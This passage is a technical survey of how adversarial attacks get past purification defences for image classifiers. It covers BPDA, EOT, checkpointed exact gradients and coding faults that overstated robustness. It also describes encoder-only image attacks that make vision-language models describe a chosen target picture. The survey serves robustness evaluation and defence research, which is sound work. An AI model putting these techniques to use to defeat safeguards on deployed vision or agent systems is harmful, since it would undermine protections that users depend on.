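The dispute over long generators goes back to two early purifiers. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) built one from PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one colour value at a time from the values before it. The purifier goes through the image in the same order and replaces each value with the most likely one within a set distance, which was 16 colour steps out of 256 in the main tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so purifying it takes 3,072 predictions in sequence.

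With a limit of 8 colour steps, the strongest attack the researchers tested reduced an ordinary classifier to 0% accuracy. Adding PixelDefend raised this to 46%. Those attacks used only the classifier's gradient, so Song and colleagues also tried attacking both models together. They unrolled the purification into one very deep differentiable network and ran the basic iterative method, another name for PGD, on it. Processing 100 images took about ten hours and left them unchanged. They attributed the failure to vanishing gradients and took it as evidence that adversarial images for the combined system are hard to find.

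The attack moves each pixel by one whole colour step in the direction of the gradient's sign, however small the gradient is, so the gradient must have been exactly zero for the images to stay unchanged. A chain of 3,072 predictions could cause this. If each prediction scaled the gradient by 0.9, the product would be about 10⁻¹⁴¹, which is far too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. But a saturated choice among the 256 possible values would also give exactly zero, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

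Song and colleagues gave two further reasons for confidence. The first was that a standard gradient-based optimiser did badly at finding images to which PixelCNN assigns high probability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker only needs an image that is misclassified after purification, not the most likely image. The second was that the purifier and classifier were separately trained models, so a change that works against one is unlikely to work against the other. Song and colleagues released their code and invited attacks.

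Athalye and colleagues avoided the unrolled network by using a simple stand-in for the purifier's gradient, and cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. They had to use a close relative of the original PixelCNN and their own classifier, but the gap is too wide for these substitutions to explain. The adversarial images existed, but the zero gradient had prevented attacks from finding them. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. As for the ten hours, they argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

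*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) has a different kind of long path because it searches for the generator output closest to the input picture. Its generator g turns a short list of numbers u into a picture, and the defence looks for the best u, usually with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starts. An attacker who wants the exact gradient must go back through every step of this search. Samangouei and colleagues cite the many Jacobians in that calculation as a reason their defence resists gradient attacks.

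But the input enters this search at every step, which makes it different from a plain product. Let u and x be single numbers, let g(u) = u, and let each step move u a tenth of the way to x:

$$u_{k+1} = 0.9\,u_k + 0.1\,x .$$

The contribution from the first step shrinks to almost nothing over 200 steps, but the contributions from the last few steps do not. Together, all the contributions add up to a derivative of 1 − 0.9²⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1. So a search that settles smoothly passes on a usable gradient, however long it runs. Where the error surface curves the other way, a step can multiply the gradient by more than 1. At 1.1 per step, 200 steps would multiply it by about 190 million. Real generators have surfaces of both kinds, and you can't tell from the number of steps which kind dominates.

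In the published results, one of the attacks on Defense-GAN could change the picture without limit, yet four classifiers behind the defense still labelled between 91.6% and 98.9% of handwritten digits correctly. Such an attack can turn a 3 into a perfect 8, and the purifier will pass the 8 to the classifier. The attack's failure therefore shows that it did not search properly. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling Defense-GAN's own search breaks the gradient.

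Samangouei and colleagues also reported that longer searches made the system more robust. Under a one-step white-box attack, one classifier kept 94.7% accuracy with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. Either a worse gradient or better purification could explain this. Their black-box tests help distinguish the two explanations, because the attack used a substitute model and sent no gradient through the search. In those tests, another classifier's accuracy rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. At least part of the benefit of a longer search therefore came from better purification.

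### A change of variables

Athalye and colleagues proposed a way around the long path. Instead of altering the picture and sending it through the purifier, the attacker writes the picture as x = h(u), where h is a function that produces only pictures the purifier leaves alone:

$$G(h(u)) = h(u).$$

The attacker can then leave out the purifier when optimising u, because the purifier would return the same picture. For example, the averaging purifier does not change any picture whose two pixels are equal, so the attacker sets x = (u, u) and needs the gradient with respect to only one number, u.

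For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the image generator g. The attack searches for a u such that g(u) is close to the original image but the classifier mislabels it, and the gradient passes through g once instead of through 200 search steps. The attack succeeded on every image, in under a minute each, and the average change was 1.46 times that needed without any defence. The set of images that g can produce therefore contains adversarial images close to the originals, and even a perfect purifier would not remove them.

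The real purifier's search often ends at a picture slightly different from the input, even when g can produce the input exactly, and this was enough to defeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on the stand-in method that had worked against PixelDefend, but it succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes largely from the imprecision of the search, so a more accurate Defense-GAN might be easier to attack.

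The change of variables exposed the weakness of the idea behind Defense-GAN, but it did not defeat either purifier as built. The method also needs a simple description of the pictures that the purifier returns unchanged. A diffusion purifier returns no picture exactly unchanged, because it adds fresh noise to every input.

### Thousands of layers and the memory they need

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier from the first section, made the paths longer again. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that it runs hundreds of denoising steps, each using a network with tens of layers. The full computation from input to classifier output therefore has thousands of layers. They list vanishing or exploding gradients and memory use as obstacles to attacking it.

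The memory problem is easier to establish. It comes from storing every layer's intermediate results. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model for 256 by 256 pixel images needs up to 25 GB to track only five denoising steps. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 500 GB, more than six large GPUs can hold. By contrast, the 100 images passed between steps take up less than 80 MB in 32-bit form.

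Kang and colleagues use this difference. Their method first runs the purifier forwards and saves only the pictures between steps. It then loads the last saved picture, repeats the final step with all its intermediate results, sends the gradient back through that step and clears the memory. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the input. This is a form of checkpointing, and it runs every step twice. On a single GPU, memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while an earlier method that kept all intermediate results could not run 30.

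Computing the gradient in segments gives the same product of Jacobians as computing it in one piece, so it can't fix a vanishing gradient. It also doesn't reduce the computing time, which can be long even for short purifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful PGD attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps, few enough to take the gradient through the whole defence. The attack started from 64 images and took two days on two data-centre GPUs, or about an hour and a half of GPU time per image.

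### Losses at intermediate steps

To deal with vanishing gradients, DiffAttack adds further objectives along the path. For each noise level there is one picture from when the purifier adds noise and another from when it removes it. DiffAttack measures the distance between the two at several noise levels and tries to increase it. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{dev}},$$

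where L_cls is an ordinary classification loss, L_dev is the average distance, and λ sets the balance. Kang and colleagues considered putting classifiers at the intermediate steps instead, but a classifier trained on clean pictures gives poor guidance on noisy ones, and training a separate classifier for each noise level would cost too much.

The gradient of an objective placed early in the denoising passes through fewer steps on its way back to the input. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten steps and 0.0027% after 100. The early objective's gradient is then about 13,000 times as large as the classifier's, so unless λ is tiny, it determines the sign of nearly every entry and the classifier has little effect on the PGD updates. The attack then makes the purifier reconstruct the picture badly, which may or may not change the label, since a picture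 of a cat can come back with a different background and still show a cat.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the extra objective doesn't fix the gradient of the classification loss itself and that too large a λ can pull the attack away from the classifier's decision boundary. Their supporting theorem links a large distance between the two sets of pictures to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of what natural images look like, but it doesn't link the distance or those errors to mistakes by the classifier.

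In the reported results, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 was 70.64% under the attack its designers had used and 46.88% under DiffAttack. With a limit of 4/255, it fell from 82.81% to 71.88%. The robust accuracy of a second type of diffusion purifier fell from 75.00% to 54.69% at 8/255. On ImageNet, with three classifiers, DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by 10 to 13 points. Spreading the extra objectives evenly over the noise levels worked better than putting them near one end.

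The attacks in these comparisons differed in more than their objective, though. The earlier attacks on both types of purifier used approximate gradients, while DiffAttack computed them step by step through the real purifier. DiffAttack also averaged over several random runs and kept attacking images that the classifier had already misclassified once. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement.

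Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) separated them in *DiffBreak*. They wrote software that computes exact gradients through diffusion purifiers, corrected faults in earlier versions, and ran DiffAttack under the same conditions as a plain attack that uses only the classification loss. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 gives two measures of robust accuracy for each attack. The stricter one counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets every purified copy right, and the other takes a majority vote among the copies.

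| Images and purifier | Measure | DiffAttack | Plain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | Every copy | 15.63% | 17.19% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | Majority vote | 39.45% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | Every copy | 3.91% | 7.03% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | Majority vote | 14.45% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | Every copy | 25% | 21.09% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | Majority vote | 42.21% | 32.81% |

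A lower figure means a stronger attack. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that also uses the input image to guide each denoising step, and the ImageNet classifier is DeiT-S. On CIFAR-10, the extra losses made little difference. DiffAttack's advantage on GDMP under majority voting was six images out of 256. On ImageNet, DiffAttack did worse by 9.4 points under majority voting, or about 24 images. The extra losses therefore gave no consistent benefit once the gradients were exact, and they may have weakened the attack on the larger images. The comparison covered only one ImageNet classifier, so how often they weaken the attack is unknown.

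Kassis and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an ordinary gradient already steers the purifier. The denoising network is itself a trained model with weaknesses, so an attack that follows gradients through it will find input changes that make it produce pictures of the wrong class. In their view, adding an objective at each step can only make the search less effective.

Their results also show that the gradient carried useful information all the way back through two purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, an attack that replaced the purifier's Jacobian with a stand-in left 72.27% of images correctly classified by majority vote, compared with 39.45% for the exact gradient. Against GDMP, the figures were 53.52% and 16.8%. The exact gradient could not have done so much better if the product of Jacobians had shrunk to zero or been lost to rounding error, so most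 of the apparent protection against earlier attacks had other causes. These results agree with the argument that small corrections need not compound as a fixed factor of 0.9 would.

Recent tests have gone back to sending the exact gradient through every denoising step, with no intermediate losses. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does this with ordinary sign steps against most of the purifiers it attacks, which clean the web pages an AI agent sees. On a sample of 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. The shorter attack on the second purifier was still making slow progress when it stopped, and someone who saw only its result could have mistaken this for a vanished gradient.

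### Stopping at an earlier stage

Shortening the path has had more success with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much larger language model uses it to write the reply. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, optimised the picture through the encoder alone. They chose a second, unrelated picture as the target and altered the first until its embedding came close to the target's, hoping the language model would then describe the target. The encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of the four open models they tested.

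On Qwen2.5-VL, restricting the gradient to the encoder produced an altered picture in about 100 seconds, while optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The restriction also cut memory use from roughly 45% of a large GPU to about 15%.

Success depended on the model. Across 1,000 random pairs of pictures, the model's description of the altered picture matched its description of the target in 41% to 47% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% to 30% for FastVLM, 9% to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.6% to 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. The ranges cover three limits on the change to each pixel, from 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, all larger than the 0.031 common in work on purifiers. A separate language model judged whether the descriptions matched, so its mistakes affect the figures.

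The low figure for Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't seem to come from a missing gradient in its encoder. When the attack aimed only to make the description wrong, by moving the embedding away from its starting point, it worked on at least 93% of pictures for every model, including this one, so the gradient could evidently change the embedding. But getting closer to the target's embedding didn't reliably produce the target's description. An objective on an earlier stage is useful only as far as that stage's output determines the final result, a limit that also weakened DiffAttack's extra losses.

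Running time doesn't measure the size of a gradient, so the 20 minutes don't show that the gradient vanished inside the language model. Each step through the full model takes far more computation, so the two searches may have completed very different numbers of steps. One search had to match a list of numbers, where every small improvement counts, while the other had to make the full model produce a particular text. The effect of a shrinking gradient also depends on the step rule. Zini and colleagues name a method that uses the gradient's sign, but their pseudocode multiplies the gradient itself by the step size. Uniform shrinking would badly slow the version in the pseudocode but wouldn't affect the sign-based one.

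The choice of optimiser alone can also decide whether an attack succeeds. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that plain PGD failed on a full vision-language model, while a different optimiser succeeded using gradients from the same model.

A direct test would record the gradient's size at the language model's output, at the embedding and at the picture. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) includes a similar check, which flags any input whose gradient is zero or causes an error when calculated. If the gradient were large at the output but zero at the embedding, it would have vanished in the language model. If it were nonzero at the picture but the attack still made no progress, the more likely causes would be the objective, the step size or the accuracy of the gradient.

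## Approximate and miscalculated gradients

A gradient can reach the input at a reasonable size and still be wrong. For PGD the damage depends mainly on the signs of its entries. If g is the true gradient and ĝ the computed one, a step of size α changes the objective by about

$$\alpha \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i).$$

Suppose all entries of the gradient g have the same size. If 60% of the computed signs are right, the wrong 40% cancel most of the benefit, and the step gains 20% of what a perfect gradient would give. An attack can therefore still make progress over many steps with a rough gradient. If only 50% are right, the step gains nothing on average, and the search stalls even though the true gradient would have made progress. Attackers risk using an approximate gradient when a purifier has no useful derivative, or when computing the exact gradient needs too much memory.

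### The identity as a stand-in

BPDA runs the real purifier forwards to get z = G(x), runs the classifier on z, and computes the classifier's gradient there. The chain rule then calls for multiplication by the purifier's transposed Jacobian. BPDA uses the Jacobian of a stand-in instead. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, so the multiplication drops out:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \nabla_z L \quad \text{at } z = G(x).$$

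Approximating the purifier by the identity function when computing gradients can work even where the true derivative is zero. A purifier that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 colour steps has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but raising a pixel by 20 steps raises the output by 16 or 24. For changes of that size, the output roughly follows the input, as it would under the identity.

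The identity approximation fails, however, for the two-pixel averaging purifier from the section on flat objectives. If the classifier's gradient is (100, −20), the true gradient for each pixel is ½ · 100 − ½ · 20 = 40, so the attack should raise both. The identity approximation instead gives (100, −20), so PGD raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. The average doesn't change, and the attack makes no progress.

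Compression programs also act as purifiers because they discard fine detail. *Keep It Real* tested several on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255. With Hyperprior, a learned compression model, the classifier's accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under PGD with the exact gradient. Replacing that gradient with the identity lowered accuracy to 10.94%, and using a U-Net, a type of image network, trained to imitate the compressor lowered it to 0.98%. Hyperprior's own gradient was evidently useless to the attack, since replacing it with random numbers made almost no difference in a longer test of 400 steps.

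Results with repeated JPEG compression also show that an exact gradient is not always the best one for an attack. When the defence compressed each picture 50 times, an attack at 8/255 left accuracy at 67.92% if it took its gradient through all 50 rounds, but at 7.10% if it took its gradient through only one.

For CRDR, a compressor that fills in realistic detail, the exact gradient did better than either stand-in at 4/255. At 16/255, a 100-step attack with the U-Net left 7.98% accuracy, while a 10-step attack with the exact gradient left 13.93%. The difference in steps probably explains this result, because 100 steps with the exact gradient left only 2.54% in a separate test on 5,000 images. *Keep It Real* suggests instead that the larger changes made the exact gradient less effective.

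### Why stand-ins fail on diffusion purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how different purifiers change a clean image. Simple filters and JPEG compression barely changed it, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. The researchers conclude that the identity function no longer describes what a diffusion purifier does.

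They also measured the effect on attacks by building adversarial images on a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then running the same images through eight other purifiers. One attack replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity in the backward pass, and another used the short purifier's real gradient. The table shows the share of images the classifier misclassified, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

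| Purifier | No attack | Identity | Real gradient of the short purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter with noise | 11.0% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 4.4% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 7.6% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
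| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The identity did worst on three diffusion purifiers, as the maps would suggest, but it did better on SSNI than on JPEG, so the type of purifier alone doesn't determine how well it works. These are also transfer tests, so a low figure partly reflects how poorly an image made for one purifier works on another.

A map of G(x) − x is only indirect evidence about gradients. A purifier that added the same fixed pattern to every picture would change each one a great deal, yet its Jacobian would be exactly the identity. Wang and colleagues also tested how the output changes when the input changes, by raising or lowering every pixel by 16/255 in five random patterns. At many positions the purified pixel moved the same way whether the pattern had raised or lowered it, whereas with an identity Jacobian it would have moved in opposite directions. Some of this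 may be an artefact, because they compared all five results with one baseline, averaged over ten runs for random purifiers, and a chance error in that baseline would shift all five comparisons in the same direction.

A learned stand-in could in principle capture what the identity misses. In August 2025, *Keep It Real* reported an attempt to train a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. Raising the limit to 64/255 cut accuracy to 12%, but random noise of the same size cut it to 27%. The paper concludes that the gradients carried no usable signal. The 15-point difference between the attack and random noise could still reflect a weak signal at the larger limit, where the changes are plainly visible.

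The likely reason is that the purifier returns a visibly different picture each time it runs on the same input, while the U-Net returns only one. The U-Net was trained to minimise the absolute difference between its output and the purifier's, and the single picture that does this best takes the median of the possible values for each pixel. This smooths away the details that vary from run to run, so the U-Net's gradient contains little information about how the input affects them. The diffusion experiments took about 2,000 GPU hours, and the researchers did not try a better stand-in.

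The same paper's exact-gradient attack on a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps shows that a useful gradient existed. Accuracy on the 64 starting pictures started at 100% and averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used a different approximation, the adjoint method, when they first tested DiffPure. In the limit of very small steps, denoising follows one differential equation and the gradient follows another. The adjoint method solves both equations backwards from the finished picture, reconstructing the intermediate pictures instead of storing them.

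In theory this gives the exact gradient, but a computer solves the equations in finite steps, so solving backward does not exactly reverse the forward solution. Suppose the equation shrinks a value h at a rate equal to h, and the solver takes steps of 0.1. Each forward step multiplies h by 0.9, and each backward step multiplies it by 1.1. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, a value of 1 becomes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Since a network's Jacobian depends on its input picture, an attack that reconstructs the pictures incorrectly also computes incorrect Jacobians.

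Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the adjoint method on SODEF, a defence that also solves a differential equation but is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. The classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy without SODEF. With SODEF, it had 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, which made the defence look helpful, but 49.28% when the attack used the full gradient, which showed that SODEF had made the classifier easier to attack.

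### Attacking a shorter purifier

Lee and Kim proposed attacking diffusion purifiers through a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise as the real purifier in fewer, larger steps. For example, if the real purifier takes 100 steps, the surrogate might take 10. The attacker backpropagates through the surrogate with all its intermediate results in memory, uses the gradient to alter the picture, and then tests the altered picture on the real purifier.

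This gradient is exact for the short purifier and approximate for the long one. Unlike the identity, it accounts for the denoising network's behavior. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under attacks using this gradient, compared with 74.38% for the adjoint method and 81.45% for BPDA. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later attacked DiffPure with exact gradients on 512 images and compared the result with those of earlier attacks. They took the adjoint figure below from Nie and colleagues and the surrogate figure from Lee and Kim. This surrogate figure is separate from the 46.84% above.

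| Gradient | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | 81.40% |
| Adjoint | 71.29% |
| Surrogate | 51.13% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 45.83% |

The attacks did not all use the same settings, so not every difference comes from the gradient. The last two are probably the fairest comparison, because Lee and Kim's usual settings match those of the exact attack, with 200 steps and each gradient averaged over 20 runs. Doubling either number did not make the exact attack noticeably stronger.

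### Faults in exact gradients

Checkpointing, which DiffAttack uses to save memory, gives an exact gradient only if each recomputed step has the same derivative as the original. For DiffBreak, Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier code and found several ways in which it failed to meet this condition.

**Mismatched time steps.** The denoising network receives the current time as an input, and DiffPure counts down from 0.1 in steps of 0.001. A common software library converts the starting time to its own number format. If the recomputation code keeps it as an ordinary number, the times are rounded differently, and the network runs at slightly different times during the gradient computation than it did in the original run. On one CIFAR-10 picture, the gradient error exceeded 90% of the correct gradient's length for starting times of 0.03 and above, and reached 100% at 0.1.

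Kassis and colleagues interpret the 100% error as a gradient nearly perpendicular to the correct one. A perpendicular gradient of the same length as the correct one would give an error of 141%. An error of 100% fits better with a faulty gradient that is very short, and PGD could still use a short gradient if its signs were right. The error is therefore evidence of a serious fault, but it doesn't measure how much the fault weakened any attack. Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier programs probably used this library.

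DiffPure adds fresh noise at every denoising step. If the code draws new noise when it recomputes these steps, the recomputed picture differs from the original, but the gradient doesn't, because the noise is added without depending on the picture. In some guided purifiers, the noise also enters the guidance calculation, so new noise does change the gradient. Kassis and colleagues record the noise and replay it. They also found that graphics software could use a different routine for the same calculation during the backward pass, which caused a relative error of only 0.007%.

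In GDMP, the purifier starts from the input and also uses it to guide every later step. Basic checkpointing follows only the path from the starting picture, so it misses the gradients through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, of the distance between the current picture and the input, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

A purifier of single numbers shows what this can do. Let it start from h₀ = x, let the network enlarge h by 10% at each step, and let the guidance pull h back towards x:

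$$h_{k+1} = 1.1\,h_k - 0.2\,(h_k - x) = 0.9\,h_k + 0.2\,x .$$

After 36 steps, the true derivative of h with respect to x is about 1.98. Code that treats the guidance as a constant keeps only the factor of 1.1 and returns 1.1³⁶, or about 30.9. Code that differentiates the pull on h but ignores the direct influence of x returns 0.9³⁶, or about 0.02. Both results have the correct sign in this example, but for a picture with thousands of pixels, the lost terms can change the signs of many gradient entries.

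Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error above 10,000 for GDMP after 36 steps. This means the faulty gradient was roughly 10,000 times as long as the correct one, so the terms it omits must normally cancel almost all of it.

DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers, misapplied Lee and Kim's surrogate method, which computes gradients through a shortened purifier. The method uses the same large steps forwards and backwards, but the attack's code ran the purifier forwards in small steps, stored the resulting images, and then went backwards in steps twice as large. DiffHammer's gradients therefore matched neither the full purifier nor the shortened one, and their relative error was about 100%.

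Kassis and colleagues checked their code by comparing every recomputed image with the one stored during the forward pass, and they report an exact match at every step. This check catches mismatched times and noise but not missing guidance gradients, because code can recompute an image exactly and still omit part of its derivative. They rely on a derivation for the guidance gradients.

### Repeating the old tests

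Kassis and colleagues attribute the overstated robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each final image only once. To isolate the effect of the gradients, they first changed them while keeping the single-run test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier result that used supposedly exact gradients. GDMP's fell to 19.53%, from 24.53% with the surrogate.

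The effect of the corrections alone is hard to determine from these figures. The new attack took only 10 steps, compared with up to 100 in earlier attacks, but it averaged each gradient over 128 runs, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of earlier work. Against DiffPure, DiffAttack had already reached 46.88% and the surrogate 48.28%, both stronger results than 62.11%, so the corrected attack only matched the best previous figures. For GDMP, the five-point fall is about 13 pictures in a sample of 256.

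Running DiffHammer against DiffPure with its original code and with corrected gradients gives a better comparison. Both results are averages over ten runs, and an attack counted as successful if any of ten purified copies fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy was 22.66% with the original code and 10.16% with the corrected gradients.

Kassis and colleagues say they found problems in every previous implementation of checkpointing, but at least one implementation can't have been affected much. Li and colleagues used a separately written attack and measured 45.83% for DiffPure, slightly below the 48.05% from the corrected code.

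### MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients matter most for a purifier that uses its input only for guidance. MimicDiffusion, for example, starts from pure noise and uses the input picture only to guide the denoising. In the single-number example, this is like replacing h₀ = x with a random number, so all of the gradient has to come through the guidance. An attack that omits that part has no meaningful gradient to follow.

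MimicDiffusion reports 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 92.26% with a larger one. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients in their attack, they measured 2.73% and 4.3%.

However, the test had changed along with the gradients. The new figures count a picture as a failure if any one of 128 purified copies fools the classifier, which is much stricter than judging a single run. When the classifier instead took a majority vote among the copies, robust accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73%. So about 67 of the 90 points lost with the first classifier are still lost under the majority vote.

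Transfer tests by Wang and colleagues also support this conclusion. Their attack never used MimicDiffusion's gradient, yet the classifier mislabelled 80.8% of the pictures, compared with 7.6% without an attack. The images and the size limit were different, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier results, but adversarial pictures for MimicDiffusion were clearly not rare.

### What the DiffBreak theorem establishes

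Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack following the exact gradient steers the diffusion purifier itself towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the usual argument for such purifiers, which is that they return only natural-looking pictures, which the classifier handles well.

Their proof starts from the probability Q(x) that the system mislabels the input x. The purifier is random, so x leads to many possible pictures x̂, each with some probability density p(x̂ | x). Written for the final picture alone, where the proof follows the whole denoising path, the probability and its gradient are

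$$Q(x) = \int P(\text{wrong} \mid \hat x)\; p(\hat x \mid x)\, d\hat x,$$

$$\nabla_x Q = \int P(\text{wrong} \mid \hat x)\; \nabla_x\, p(\hat x \mid x)\, d\hat x .$$

The classifier always gives the same answer for a given purified picture. Changing x can only change how likely the purifier is to produce that picture, so raising Q means making the misclassified pictures more likely. The purifier's stored weights stay the same, although the paper describes this as changing its parameters. The notation means only that the purifier's behaviour depends on its input.

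Nobody can evaluate these integrals directly for a real purifier, so the proof rewrites the gradient as an average over the purifier's random noise. To estimate it, an attacker fixes the noise, computes the ordinary gradient through the purifier and the classifier, and repeats with new noise. The average of these gradients approaches the gradient of Q as the number of runs grows. A standard attack with EOT computes this average, so an attacker needs no special objective to influence the purifier.

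The theorem establishes what the gradient means and removes one reason to think that a purifier must be immune, but it does not show that the attack will succeed. The gradient may be close to zero at the starting picture, the search may stop at a local peak, or no picture within the size limit may have a high failure rate. If Q could rise only from 1% to 2% inside the limit, the attack could follow its gradient perfectly and the system would still be right 98% of the time.

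The proof also assumes that everything is smooth. Q would have a well-defined gradient if the purifier returned one of two stored pictures at random, with odds that depended on x. But with the noise fixed, the purifier's output would stay constant as x changed and then jump, so every individual gradient would be zero, and so would their average.

The proof uses nothing specific to diffusion, so it applies to any smooth random step in front of a classifier, including one that works well. The claim that the attack targets the purifier "rather than the classifier" depends on how one writes the formula, since the averaged version computes the same gradient by backpropagating through both. The case against DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion therefore depends on the measurements.

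### Defences that still report robustness

Researchers have reported substantial robustness for some newer defences tested with exact gradients. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial pictures back into their clean originals, whereas DiffPure uses a model trained only to generate pictures. Their purifier was on average 4.4 points more robust under the same checkpointed attack that reduced DiffPure to 45.83%.

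The realistic version of CRDR in *Keep It Real* also retained some accuracy, though less than a short attack suggested. At 4/255 with the exact gradient, accuracy was 36.10% after 10 steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The small drop between 100 and 400 steps suggests that running this attack longer would barely lower accuracy further, although a different attack might.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies a picture's embedding instead of its pixels. CLIP is a model that labels a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Before this comparison, CLIPure adjusts the picture's embedding to make it more typical of clean pictures. One version measures how typical the embedding is with a diffusion model of embeddings, and the other uses its similarity to a caption that names no object. Zhang and colleagues report 91.1%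 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, against previous bests of 71.7% and 59.6%.

Those figures come from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks. Lee and Kim found it weaker than PGD with averaged gradients against randomized purifiers. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. Their finding applies most directly to the version of CLIPure that uses a diffusion model. An attack on a purifier that adjusts the embedding by following a gradient also needs second derivatives, as does an attack on a guided purifier.

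*NADD*, from January 2026, also reports its 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 2.07 points above the previous best. Its faster diffusion sampler takes fewer than 38 steps, so the full gradient can be sent through the defence without a surrogate. It purifies an image in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 47 for the previous best method, which makes thorough attacks more practical.

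NADD differs from earlier purifiers mainly in adding much more noise, along with a correction that keeps the result close to the input. The paper says that NADD's robustness does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but it also conjectures that the extra noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, some of the reported robustness may come from poor gradient estimates, and averaging those estimates over more runs would reduce it.

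## Random generators and noisy gradients

How many runs an attacker has to average depends on how much a generator's output varies for the same input. A diffusion purifier's output varies a great deal. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purified the same CIFAR-10 picture repeatedly with new noise and compared the directions in which the purifier moved it. The average correlation between runs was 0.22, compared with 0.93 when they reused the noise and slightly altered the picture instead. They estimate that the noise adds about 170 times as much variance to the output as input changes of the size an attacker is allowed to make, or about 13 times as much when measured as distance.

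Let r stand for all the random numbers in one run, and G_r for the generator with those numbers fixed. Each G_r is a deterministic function with its own Jacobian. Changing r therefore changes the generated picture, the classifier's gradient at that picture, and the Jacobian used to propagate this gradient back to the input. Liu and Wei computed attacks on the same input pictures under two sets of noise, and the resulting input changes had an average correlation of 0.08.

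### Averaging over runs

EOT replaces the gradient of one run with an average over N runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(C(G_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(C(G_{r_i}(x)),y\big).$$

The left side is the gradient of the average loss over all possible noise. If single-run gradients scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ, the average over N independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

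Suppose the true value of one gradient entry is 1, and estimates from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how often the average of the runs has the right sign. The last column shows the gain from a PGD step, calculated with the formula from the previous section and assuming that all entries are alike.

| Runs averaged | Typical error | Right sign | Share of a perfect step's gain |
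|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% | 47% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81% | 63% |
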